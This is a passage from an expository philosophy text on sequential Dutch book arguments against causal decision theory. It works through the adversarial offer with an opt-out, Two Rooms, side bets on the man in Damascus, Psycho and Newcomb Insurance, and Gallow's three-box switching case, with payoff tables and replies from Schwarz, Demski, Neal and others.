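The buyer in the adversarial offer regrets his purchase as soon as he has paid, because he then thinks his box is probably empty. A seller might try to turn this regret into a sure loss by letting him undo the purchase for a small fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered this but saw that a buyer who knows the rules may foresee that he will return any box he buys, and so never buy one. They therefore put the extra choice before the offer.

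### The offer with an opt-out

On Sunday the seller predicts which box, if any, the buyer will buy, and fills the boxes by the usual rule. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. If he refuses, she offers him the boxes on Tuesday at $1 each. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whatever he does on Tuesday, and he knows all this from the start.

| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted no purchase |
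|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Monday | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, then buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Refuse, then buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Refuse, then decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nothing he does on Monday or Tuesday affects which column he is in. Paying is a sure loss because he loses $0.20 in all three columns, while refusing twice costs him nothing in any of them.

A follower of CDT pays all the same. He knows that on Tuesday he will buy a box, because one of them always has a causal expectation of at least $0.50. He also knows that the seller has probably foreseen which. Suppose he is certain that she predicted a purchase and thinks either box equally likely. If she predicted box 1, he has a 0.75 chance of buying it and losing $1, and a 0.25 chance of buying box 2 and gaining $2, which comes to −$0.25 on average. The same goes for box 2, so

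U(refuse) = 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.25

U(pay) = −0.20

and paying looks better by five cents.

The −$0.25 is a causal expectation, since the weights of 0.5 are the buyer's unconditional credences in states he can't affect. It is also the conditional expectation, because refusing on Monday is no evidence about what the seller predicted on Sunday. Causalists objected that the argument from the single offer relied on an average they reject, but that objection doesn't apply here, because the buyer calculates the −$0.25 by their own method.

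The seller's accuracy affects only how much she can charge. She can charge any amount below $0.25 if she is 75% accurate, and any amount below $0.97 if she is 99% accurate. With an accuracy of 51% and a prize of $2.02, she can charge about one cent. She would prefer the buyer to refuse the $0.20 deal, because she expects to make $0.25 on Tuesday if he does.

### One purchase with two values

On Monday the buyer expects to lose $0.25 by buying a box the next day. On Tuesday he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying one, although he has learned nothing new about the boxes. Solomon attributes such reversals to a difference in how CDT treats present and future acts. CDT evaluates a present act with unconditional credences, but it treats a future act like any other uncertain event. On Monday the buyer can therefore take into account that the box he buys will probably be empty. On Tuesday the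 purchase is his present act, so CDT ignores the evidence it provides that the box is empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs, and both follow CDT. She pays the $0.20 because she is forecasting what her husband will do. When the buyer makes the Monday decision himself, he is likewise forecasting his own later choice.

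The buyer's change of mind resembles that of the agent who pays for a contract to one-box before the predictor studies her and would later pay to escape it. But she has an excuse, because in between she loses her influence over what goes into the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence, since the seller filled the boxes on Sunday and the buyer can't affect their contents on either day. They consider the buyer's inconsistency much more serious for this reason, and because it leads to a sure loss.

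On Tuesday the buyer does control a purchase that he could only forecast on Monday, so a causalist could reply that something changes overnight. But his forecast was pessimistic because of what the boxes contain, and he still can't control that on Tuesday.

### What the case needs

The argument requires that the buyer can't bind himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he could, he would have no use for the opt-out, because by his Monday credences, binding himself to buy box 1 is worth $0.50 and binding himself to decline is worth $0, and both are better than paying $0.20 to opt out. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it realistic to assume that people can't bind themselves at will.

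He must also foresee that he will buy a box, though not which one. If he were sure on Monday that he would buy box 2, he would think it probably empty and would want box 1 on Tuesday. He does not have to be certain that he will buy. Since declining costs nothing, his expected loss is $0.25 multiplied by his probability of buying, so he pays $0.20 if that probability is above 80%.

Finally, the seller's prediction must concern only what the buyer would do if he reached the sale. If she also predicted whether he would opt out, and counted opting out as not buying, she would fill both boxes whenever she expected him to opt out. A buyer who was sure he would opt out would then give each box at least a 0.75 chance of being full. Staying in and buying one box would be worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 to him, so he would no longer want to pay to opt out.

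The agent doesn't have to follow CDT on Monday to pay then, since an evidentialist who expected to follow it on Tuesday would pay too. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the agent can be exploited because of the purchase CDT recommends on Tuesday, not because of his reasoning on Monday.

### Two Rooms

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, builds a similar case on the Frustrater, a decision problem from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019). In the Frustrater, the agent can take one of two boxes, which contain $100 between them, or an envelope containing $40. CDT always recommends one of the boxes, although people who take a box usually get nothing.

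In Two Rooms, the agent first chooses between Room 1, where she receives $35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. She knows that in Room 2 she would take a box. If the predictor is almost infallible, she expects to get almost nothing there, so she chooses Room 1. Spencer shows that the predictor can be a good deal worse than that. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.4 to each box's holding all the money and 0.2 to an even split, and thinks she has only a 0.2 chance of picking the right box when one box holds everything. Then

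U(Room 2) = 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

and she still prefers the $35.

Spencer says that a decision *guarantees* an amount if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it, and *forces* an amount if she knows that every option would. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a given amount to one that forces less. Room 2 guarantees $40, because she could take the envelope, and Room 1 forces $35. The principle rests on the idea that extra options never make a decision less attractive to a rational agent. She should like a choice among the envelope and the two boxes at least as much as the envelope alone, and she prefers the envelope alone to $35.

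Spencer applies the principle only to perfectly rational agents, who fully expect to choose well. Someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick one of the worst options on offer might sensibly choose Room 1 to protect herself. If CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, an agent who knows that she always follows it is perfectly rational in this sense, so she should prefer Room 2. But she prefers Room 1, so Spencer concludes that CDT is false. Choosing Room 1 is sensible for someone who will go on to take a box, and Spencer doesn't criticise her for it. He says that "the mistake lies in embodying CDT", that is, in being an agent who knows she will always do what CDT recommends.

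If we subtract $40 from every payoff, Two Rooms becomes a choice between paying $5 and facing a problem in which declining is free. It then has the same form as the opt-out. The buyer who pays on Monday violates the Guaranteed Principle too, because paying makes him certain to lose $0.20, while he could guarantee himself $0 by declining Tuesday's offer. Both cases assume that the agent foresees her later choice and can't settle it in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on the premise that a sure loss the buyer could have avoided shows a defect in his decision theory.

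Spencer rejects that premise and uses the Guaranteed Principle instead, because a betting case adapted from Ahmed convinces him that a perfectly rational agent can choose her way into a sure loss. In that case the agent's earlier and later selves rank the possible plans differently, so each can act sensibly and still leave her worse off. Spencer points out that no such disagreement excuses the agent in Two Rooms. If she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, the plan to take a given box is worth $50 and the plan to take the envelope is worth $40. Her earlier and later selves agree that every plan that goes through Room 2 is better than $35, and she still chooses Room 1. The same holds for the buyer, whose three free plans are worth $0.50, $0.50 and $0 by his Monday credences.

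Causalists can't easily reject the Guaranteed Principle, because it resembles causal dominance. Solomon instead denies that a causalist must take a box in the Frustrater, since a risk-averse causalist may take the envelope. If she expects to take it, she expects $40 from Room 2 and goes in. This reply works for someone risk-averse enough to be sure of taking the envelope. But the deliberating agent in Solomon's example, who squares the probability of getting at least a given amount, ends up only about 85% inclined to take it. If that is also her chance of taking it, she has about a 0.87 chance of getting at least $40 in Room 2. By her risk-weighted formula, the room is then worth about 0.87² × $40, or $30, so she chooses the $35 after all.

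Solomon also admits that causalists who think such risk aversion is irrational have a harder time with Two Rooms than with the Frustrater. They can dismiss the appeal of the envelope as misplaced caution, but it isn't obvious that caution explains why choosing Room 1 seems wrong.

### Whether CDT recommends buying on Tuesday

Schwarz denies that CDT, properly stated, permits the purchase in the two-day case. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer act on the credences he had before deliberating. In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz calls this version of the theory "strawman CDT", because it would let someone choose an act while knowing that another was certain to be better. Dmitri Gallow replied in a comment that people do hold orthodox CDT, although he wouldn't tie it to the credences before deliberation either. Schwarz's own version permits only ratifiable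 acts, and none of Tuesday's options is ratifiable, so the buyer should remain undecided.

If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer expects to make a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. The agent in Two Rooms could reason in the same way. If she is undecided between the boxes and the Frustrater can't foresee which she will take, she expects $50 in Room 2.

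But this part of the reply changes the case, because Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the seller can predict the buyer's choice no matter how he makes it. If she can foresee the outcome of his indecision, he has no stable option on Tuesday. Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than buying even then, and if that is right, the problem disappears. But if the norms of rationality don't settle the choice, a buyer who thinks, for whatever reason, that he will buy a box should pay the $0.20 on Monday.

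Schwarz is unsure what to say in general about problems without a stable solution. Perhaps every option is forbidden, or none is forbidden and none permitted, or it is indeterminate which are permitted. He also tentatively suggests a rule for choosing among the unstable options. The rule would help the critics if causalists adopted it. It compares groups of options, scoring each group by the average causal expectation of its members on the assumption that the agent will choose one of them. It keeps the best of the groups that pass the stability test, and if there is no stable solution within that group, it permits every option in it.

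In the adversarial offer, the group "box 1 or box 2" passes. If the buyer assumes that he will buy one of the boxes and is equally likely to choose either, each has a causal expectation of about $0.69, compared with $0 for declining. Declining by itself fails, because a buyer who is sure he will decline expects to gain at least $1.25 from either box. So the rule permits buying a box, even from a seller who foresees which one, and a buyer who expects to use the rule in that way has a reason to pay on Monday. Schwarz says he sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right, so he would need a different rule to get the verdict he finds intuitive.

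### A Dutch book or a precaution

The Monday payment is a Dutch book by the definition used so far, because a single transaction is enough if the agent finds it acceptable and it loses money in every state. It is an odd one, though, because the buyer makes one payment to avoid a sale that then never takes place, whereas the agent who bought tickets on both rain and no rain made two bets that together guaranteed her loss.

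Ordinary people sensibly make such payments. A gambler who can't trust himself may pay for software that blocks betting sites, even though he could keep the money and not bet. His purchase doesn't show that he reasoned badly about whether to buy the software. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow (2021) accepts that someone who fears she will choose irrationally later may have a reason to restrict her options now.

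But the gambler regards his future betting as a mistake. A buyer who thinks CDT is right and that it requires him to buy a box on Tuesday has to say that his purchase will be rational, that he will make it with the same aims and the same information about the boxes, and that it is worth $0.20 to stop himself. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who defends the purchase. A causalist who agrees with Schwarz, however, can call the payment a precaution against a purchase his theory doesn't endorse.

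That defence doesn't require the buyer to be weak-willed. In Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, choosing an act means forming an intention to perform it. So if the buyer is undecided and ends up buying a box, he does something he never chose to do. On Monday he only needs to know whether he will end up with a box, since ending up with one costs him $0.25 on average either way. Schwarz says it would be "somewhat problematic" if CDT permitted choices that added up to a sure loss, but he doesn't think it does here.

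The inconsistency between the two days also counts less against CDT if no rival can avoid it. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem under the assumptions about knowledge that make CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent.

Schwarz's defence is not available in every case where a causalist pays because of her later choices. In one of Gallow's examples, a predictor who is right 80% of the time has predicted which of three boxes, A, B or C, the agent will take. He put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one in the cycle A–B–C–A, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. If she must choose between only A and B, B's causal expectation is $70 higher than A's, whatever her credences. Likewise, C is $70 better than B, and A is $70 better than C.

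The agent can take box A now, or turn it down and choose between B and C. She knows that if she turned A down, she would take C, and she prefers A to C, so she will take A. For $60 she can change the order of the boxes, so that she is offered B first and chooses between A and C if she turns it down. She would then take B, because she knows that she would otherwise end up with A. She values B at $70 more than A, so she pays the $60.

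The payment isn't a sure loss, because B might contain $100 and leave her ahead. But on average the box brings her nothing, and she ends up $60 poorer. She could have turned A down and then taken B for free, which would have left her $60 better off in every state. Each choice she makes or foresees here is between two options, and the same one has the higher causal expectation whichever she is going to choose. Versions of CDT that disagree about the adversarial offer agree about choices like these, so she can't say that she paid to protect herself from a mistake.

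## Side bets bought before a choice and sold back after it

The buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale because he values the same purchase at −$0.25 on one day and at $0.50 or more on the next. A bookie can profit more directly from such a gap. An agent who follows CDT ignores the evidence an act provides, but only while she is choosing the act, so she may value a bet on the act's outcome differently during the choice than just before or just after it. The bookie sells her the bet when she values it more and buys it back when she values it less.

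### A bet on escaping Death

Abram Demski (2019), in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, tries this on the man in Damascus. Suppose the man has deliberated until he is evenly divided between staying and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death's appointment book is right nine times in ten. A bookie lets him add a side bet to whichever choice he makes. It costs 1 unit of value and pays 3 if he survives. His causal expectation of surviving is 0.5 in either city, so the side bet adds

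0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5

and he takes it. Once he has picked a city, he looks at the bet as a forecaster would. The book probably names the city he picked, so he gives himself a 0.1 chance of surviving, and his claim to 3 units is worth only 0.3. The bookie offers him 0.5 to hand it back, and he accepts. He has paid 1 and received 0.5, so he is 0.5 worse off whether he lives or dies, and whatever the book says.

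The man might foresee the second deal and refuse the first. Demski's bookie prevents this refusal by offering the second deal either way. If the man refused the first deal, the second gives him 0.5 now, and he owes 3 if he survives.

| | He survives | He dies | Causal expectation while choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both deals | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Take only the first | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Take only the second | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
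| Take neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The man knows that he will accept the second deal in any case. While he is choosing, he expects that deal to cost him 1 unit if he has no side bet and 0.5 if he has one, so he buys the side bet to reduce the cost of his own later sale. He would be better off taking neither deal, but he can't bind himself to refuse the second.

A follower of EDT gives herself a 0.1 chance of surviving throughout. She turns down the first deal, which is worth −0.7 to her, and accepts the second, which is worth +0.2.

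The man would pay up to 1.5 for the claim when he chooses, and afterwards he would sell it for anything above 3 times the book's error rate. The bookie can therefore make a sure profit with any book that is right more than half the time.

The man can't justify the sale by saying that, after buying the bet, he learned which city he had picked. He thought he had a 0.1 chance of surviving if he stayed and the same chance if he fled, so learning which he had done didn't change his credence that he would survive. Demski replies more generally that an agent shouldn't have paid so much for a bet if she could foresee wanting to sell it at a loss whatever she learned.

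### Why the price changes

If the man's credence in surviving stayed at 0.1, something else must have changed. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, examines a result that identifies it. In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, the agent weights outcomes by her credences in conditionals such as "if I went to Aleppo, I would survive". While the man is evenly divided, his credence in this conditional is an average of two cases. If he is in fact going to Aleppo, the book probably says Aleppo, and the conditional has a probability of 0.1. If he is in fact staying, the book probably says Damascus, so Aleppo would have been safe, and the conditional has a probability of 0.9. The average is

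0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

When he goes to Aleppo, the second case drops out and leaves 0.1.

The general proof is short. Suppose the agent does A. Then "if she were to do A, S would obtain" is true exactly when S is true. So, given A, the conditional and S have the same probability:

P(if A, then S would obtain | A) = P(A and S) / P(A) = P(S | A)

The right-hand side is the weight that EDT uses, so once an agent has updated on her own act, her causal expectation of that act equals its conditional expectation.

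Gibbard and Harper proved this in 1978, assuming that for any act and any S, either S would obtain if she did the act or S would not obtain if she did it. Lewis rejected that assumption because nothing seems to settle how an untossed coin would have landed. Fusco shows that the proof also works for Lewis's kind of theory, in which the conditionals are about what the *chance* of S would be.

This blocks an obvious way of closing the gap between the two prices. Egan thought an agent should judge each act by the causal credences she would have after performing it. Such an agent would give the man's side bet the same price during the choice and afterwards. But by the collapse result, she would also calculate exactly what a follower of EDT does, and she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causalist can treat this as a point against Egan, since it suggests that the appeal to later credences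 restates an old evidentialist argument.

Fusco prefers another reply, which questions whether agents should update by conditioning on their own acts. If an agent is sure that an act would give S a certain chance, then on performing the act she should adopt that chance as her credence in S. Fusco only sketches this rule and doesn't apply it to bets. If the man in Damascus followed the version for agents who are unsure of the chances, he would arrive in Aleppo with a credence of 0.5 that he would survive, and would refuse to sell his claim for 0.5 units. He would escape this bookie, but he would think he had an even chance of surviving, although nine out of ten people in his position die.

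### A ticket on any disputed act

In 2020, Demski extended the trade to every decision in which some act's causal expectation, U(A), differs from its conditional expectation, V(A). This time the bookie sells the bet first and buys it back during the choice.

Suppose U(A) is the larger. Before the agent chooses, the bookie sells her a ticket that takes effect only if she does A. It pays her U(A) minus whatever the act turns out to be worth, and if that difference is negative she pays the bookie. (If V(A) is the larger, the payments run the other way.) Before the choice she is only forecasting, so the ticket is worth

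P(A) × [U(A) − V(A)]

to her, which is positive. While she is choosing, she evaluates each act causally. If she considers doing A, the ticket's causal expectation is U(A) − U(A), which is zero. If she considers anything else, the ticket is void. Either way she will sell it for any positive sum.

For the man in Damascus, let survival be worth 100 units and death nothing, and let A be going to Aleppo. Then U(A) is 50 and V(A) is 10. The ticket pays 50 if he goes to Aleppo and dies (his family can collect), and costs him 50 if he goes and survives. Beforehand it is worth

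0.5 × (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50) = 20

and the bookie charges 10. As the man makes his choice, the bookie offers 5 for the ticket, he sells, and he is down 5 wherever he goes.

He sells the ticket whatever his credences are at the time. If he keeps it and goes to Aleppo, he gets exactly 50 whether he lives or dies. If he sells it and goes to whichever city looks safer, his causal expectation is at least 55. If he is going to stay in Damascus, the ticket is void, so selling it gains him 5.

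The scheme doesn't yet work, because a man who foresees selling the ticket for 5 won't pay 10 for it. But the bookie can use the earlier remedy and offer the second deal to everyone, so that a man without a ticket receives 5 and owes the bookie whatever a ticket would pay. By his credences before choosing, he would lose 15 on average from that deal alone. Buying the ticket first limits his loss to 5, so he buys it.

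### Acts the agent is unlikely to perform

The ticket's value before the choice is proportional to P(A), so the bookie can't make money on an act that the agent is certain not to perform. This matters most for Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer disagrees with EDT only about the value of one-boxing, which she does not intend to do.

Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will take only one box, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Her credence that the million is there is then 0.108, so one-boxing has a causal expectation of $108,000 and a conditional expectation of $900,000. Before she chooses, a ticket on the difference that counts only if she one-boxes is worth 1% of $792,000, or $7,920. When she reaches for both boxes, the ticket becomes void, and she will sell it for a dollar.

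Alex Mennen objected that the argument fails once we specify where the 1% comes from. Suppose it is the chance that the agent's hand slips and she takes one box by accident. The ticket is then worth something only if she slips. If her decision to sell it takes effect only when she succeeds in taking both boxes, she still has the ticket when she slips, and the bookie has no sure profit. If she can also decide what happens to the ticket when she slips, she will keep it. The causal expectation of $108,000 is for one-boxing on purpose, so it gives her no reason to sell the ticket if she one-boxes by accident.

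She may instead expect to learn something before she chooses that might change her mind. Mennen points out that the ticket must then specify whether U(A) is her causal expectation now or at the time of choice. If it is her expectation now, she may later find the ticket worth keeping. If it is her expectation at the time of choice, she won't buy the ticket, because it will be worth something only if she performs an act that looks second-best to her at that time, and she knows she won't.

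Demski concedes that the argument doesn't apply to an agent who knows what she will do. But an agent can follow a definite rule without knowing this, because she may not have finished working out what the rule recommends. Demski also thinks that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to everyone, including people whose hands sometimes slip, and that CDT advises such people to accept a Dutch book even if they don't end up in one.

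The first answer seems right, and it covers the man in Damascus, who doesn't know where he will go. The second is less convincing, because a slip isn't a choice and it is hard to see how CDT's recommendations apply to it. Demski also allows that an agent with limited reasoning ability may lose small amounts in this way without being irrational, and the amounts shrink in proportion to P(A). The bookie can therefore win little from a two-boxer who has made up her mind.

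### Bets that change the choice

Dutch book arguments usually assume that a bet doesn't affect the outcome being bet on. This assumption is harmless for bets on the weather, but less so for bets on what the agent is about to do.

One reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* illustrated the problem with an agent choosing between two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, so she will go right only if a cosmic ray scrambles her decision. A ray also does damage worth −1,000. The causal expectation of going right is about −10, while the conditional expectation is −1,010, because going right would mean that a ray had struck. A bookie might try to exploit this gap by offering her a bet that pays 12 if she goes right and no ray has struck. But the bet would make going right the sensible choice, so going right would no longer be a sign of a ray and the gap would disappear.

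Demski answered by making the bets tiny. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before she chooses, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a claim to 2 units if she goes right and a ray has struck. While she is choosing to go left, she sells the claim for a tenth of that price. She loses nine tenths of a millionth of a unit, and the stakes were too small to affect her choice. This answers the reader's objection but is open to Mennen's, since the claim was valuable only if she failed to go left.

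Small stakes can still decide between two acts that are exactly tied, as Demski acknowledges. The cities are tied for the man in Damascus, but the tie doesn't help him, because he sells the ticket whichever city the stakes lead him to choose.

In these arguments, "CDT" covers any theory that evaluates an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it. Demski concludes only that such a theory should agree with the conditional expectation of every act that has a positive probability, not that EDT is correct. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a theory that satisfies this condition in Damascus. When its follower imagines going to Aleppo instead, she imagines Death's book saying Aleppo too, because the entry came from an accurate prediction of how she decides. She therefore never expects to do better in the other city, and the side bet has the same low value for her at every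 stage. Most causalists would refuse to reason like this, since the book was written weeks ago and the man can't change what it says.

### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), describes a case in which the agent's own act serves as the first bet. She may press a button, which costs her $1 if a predictor expected her to press and earns her $1 if the predictor expected her not to. Not pressing is free. Before she learns the prediction, she may bet that it was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

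| | Predicted she would press | Predicted she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Pressing is in effect a $1 bet that the predictor was wrong, and the second bet is that it was right. An agent who makes both bets loses $0.50 in each column. This is a sure loss because she can't affect the prediction.

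She will make the second bet if she thinks the predictor is more than 75% accurate. At 90%, for example, it is worth 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 1.50 = $0.30. Her act is already in the past by then, so CDT and EDT agree that she should take it. Whether she presses depends on her credence p that the predictor expected her to. If she foresees that she will bet,

U(press) = −0.50

U(don't press) = −1.50p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 2p

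and CDT tells her to press if p is above 0.5. If she gives no thought to the later bet, pressing is worth 1 − 2p and not pressing is worth nothing, so she presses if p is *below* 0.5. So planning ahead reverses the credences at which she is caught, but it doesn't remove them.

Deliberation alone doesn't rule out pressing either. If she plans ahead and starts with p at 0.7, pressing looks better, so she becomes more confident that she will press, which raises p further. Versions of CDT that compare row sums, such as Gallow's and Barnett's, also don't rule out pressing, because both rows add up to −$1 once the later bet is included.

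Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that a better version of CDT never lets her press. With a predictor who can foresee even how her indecision will end, Schwarz finds three states in which her deliberation could come to rest:

- She is sure she will press, and expects to lose $0.50. Not pressing looks worse, at −$1.50.
- She is sure she won't press, and expects to gain $0.50. Pressing looks worse, at −$0.50.
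- She is evenly undecided, and expects to break even. Settling on either act looks worse, at −$0.50.

Best-equilibrium CDT picks the second, in which she doesn't press. Even if she starts with a credence of 0.7 that the predictor expected her to press, that credence should fall to near zero, because she should conclude that she won't press. She then bets on the predictor and wins, as a follower of EDT does. Schwarz counts the case as a reason to prefer best-equilibrium CDT to permissive versions, which allow any stable choice and so seem to allow pressing.

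Even permissive versions may not allow pressing. Pressing is stable only if not pressing would have left her worse off, and the −$1.50 for not pressing assumes that she would still have bet on the predictor. Schwarz suggests that she might not have. A two-boxer can think, "if I had taken only the opaque box, I would have known it was empty", and this agent can likewise think that if she hadn't pressed, she would have known the prediction was wrong. She would then have declined the bet and ended up with $0, which is better than the −$0.50 from pressing, so pressing isn't stable. But an agent who updated in the usual way on not having pressed would conclude that the predictor had foreseen it, and would bet. The defence depends on what she would have believed after doing something she was sure she wouldn't do, and Schwarz admits that the answer isn't obvious.

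### Newcomb Insurance

The same book contains a related puzzle in which the agent makes money. In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box and nothing otherwise. After taking one box or both, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

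| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, the causalist will bet "right" whichever boxes she has taken. But whatever the predictor did, each plan that ends in "right" leaves her $50 worse off than a plan that begins with the other choice of boxes and ends in "wrong". Ahmed uses this against a common complaint about one-boxers, that they could have done better whatever the predictor did, since the same is true of a causalist who goes through both stages of Newcomb Insurance.

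This is Psycho Insurance with a different starting point. If we subtract $75 from every total, divide by 100 and read "both boxes" as "press", we get the earlier table. A theory that depends only on differences between payoffs has to treat the two cases alike, even though taking both boxes and betting "right" guarantees a gain of $25, while pressing and betting guarantees a loss of $0.50.

Neal argues that nobody could set up Newcomb Insurance without fantastic technology. If this is right, it should apply to Psycho Insurance as well. Suppose the agent uses CDT to compare whole plans. The two plans that end in "right" are dominated, so she considers only the two that end in "wrong". If p is her credence that the predictor expected one box, taking one box is worth $75 and taking both is worth

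175p − 25(1 − p) = 200p − 25

The two are equal when p is 0.5, and she goes back and forth between them like the agent who keeps pressing Neal's button. Her final choice is then effectively random, and if p is 0.5 it will match the prediction only half the time. But the puzzle requires her to believe that the predictor is more than 75% accurate. Neal thinks that even this accuracy would take a detailed simulation of her mind, because the predictor would have to follow every passing distraction, including her thoughts about dinner. Putting up to $50 in the transparent box doesn't change this.

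If the predictor did run such a simulation, the agent might be the copy. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and expects her counterpart to take one box and bet "right". If she does the same, she gets $125. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" gets her $175 if she is the original. If she is the copy, that choice makes the predictor leave the box empty, and the original, whose winnings she cares about as her own, loses $75. The average is $50, which is less than $125, so CDT tells her to take one box and bet "right", as EDT does. Neal doubts that even this version is possible, because a mind that keeps changing its decision would magnify the smallest error in the simulation.

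The argument is less damaging to Ahmed than it looks. The agent who goes back and forth is comparing plans that end in a bet she won't want to make later. If she sees this, she compares only the plans that end in "right". Taking one box is then worth 200p − 75 dollars and taking both is worth $25, so she takes one box if p is above 0.5. Leaning that way makes her more confident that it is best, so she doesn't vacillate, and a predictor who knew how people like her start out could forecast her choice by ordinary means. Neal grants that this reasoning appears stable, but doubts that careful people would let a first impression decide. Neal also thinks that many participants would compare whole plans, and that a predictor can't exclude them when the point of the puzzle is to test such methods.

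On Schwarz's analysis, an agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT takes one box and bets "right" without any simulation. An agent who could settle her whole plan in advance might do worse. Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, and finds that the only stable plan is to bet "wrong" and let the coin choose the boxes, which brings $75 on average. Someone who decides one step at a time gets $125 if the predictor is infallible.

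### Switching boxes for $60

Gallow's three boxes are a harder case for best-equilibrium CDT. In the version described earlier, the agent paid to change the order of her choices. In another version, she tells an assistant which box to fetch, and before leaving, the assistant offers to fetch the next box in the cycle A–B–C–A instead, for $60. The predictor, again right 80% of the time, has put nothing in the box he expected her to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that.

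Suppose she has asked for A. She can keep it or pay to switch to B, and C is no longer available. If a is her credence that she will keep A, Gallow calculates that

U(keep A) = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 70a − 60

Switching is $10 better whatever a is, so she pays. The assistant would have offered C if she had asked for B, and A if she had asked for C, and she would have paid in either case.

After switching, she has an 80% chance of an empty box, a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of the bill. With the fee, her average result is

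0.8 × (−60) + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × (−160) = −$60

A follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even on average. If the predictor is infallible, the causalist is certain to lose exactly $60. But this is a loss certain given her acts and not a sure loss, as the payoffs for each prediction show:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for A, switch to B | +$40 | −$60 | −$160 |
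| Ask for B, keep it | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |

She would have made $40 if the predictor had expected her to end up with A, and nothing she did prevented that. Still, she would have been $60 better off in every column if she had asked for B at the start and kept it.

Gallow denies that the causalist can blame her circumstances, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, because someone indifferent between A and B would never pay to switch and would make more money in the same environment. Schwarz disagrees. Suppose the predictor is infallible and two people both ask for A first. The follower of EDT will keep A, so A contains nothing and B contains $100. The causalist will switch, so A contains a bill for $100 and B contains nothing. The predictor has given her worse boxes, much as it does to two-boxers. That explains why she is right to want B once she has asked for A, since keeping A would cost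 her $100, but it doesn't explain the fee, because she could have asked for the same empty box B at the start.

Schwarz also points out that CDT gives her no stable choice of which box to ask for first. If she is sure she will ask for A and switch to B, she can infer that C contains $100, so she would rather ask for B and switch to C. The puzzle therefore needs a predictor who can foresee what she will choose even when CDT doesn't settle the choice. If the predictor can't, all three predictions are equally likely once she has named a box, and she should keep that box for free.

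The adversarial offer also needed such a predictor, but there Schwarz could say that the buyer paid to avoid a foolish purchase. In Gallow's case, the agent's three possible first requests are exactly alike, so she cannot be paying the $60 to correct a mistake. Schwarz finds it "really" odd that she would pay to exchange whichever box she had asked for. Gallow accepts that she should pay, and attributes the loss to a conflict between her successive selves.

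## What a sure loss across time shows

The buyer who pays $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's sale ends up poorer in every state, and so does the man in Damascus who buys a side bet and sells it back for less. Both follow CDT at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a series of choices a "dynamic choice problem" when it serves a person's concerns badly although each choice seems to serve them well. Such a series doesn't always contain a mistake, so critics of CDT need a reason to blame the theory for the loss.

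### A couple who disagree about the weather

David Christensen argued in 1991 that a sure loss across time need not be a sign of irrationality. His argument starts with a married couple who share a bank account. Suppose the wife has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain on Sunday, and the husband has a credence of 0.4. A bookie sells her a ticket for $0.65 that pays $1 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from him for $0.45. If it rains, the dollar she collects from the bookie cancels the dollar her husband owes him, so the couple loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Yet neither of them is irrational, because they may have read different forecasts, and rationality doesn't require spouses to have the same credences.

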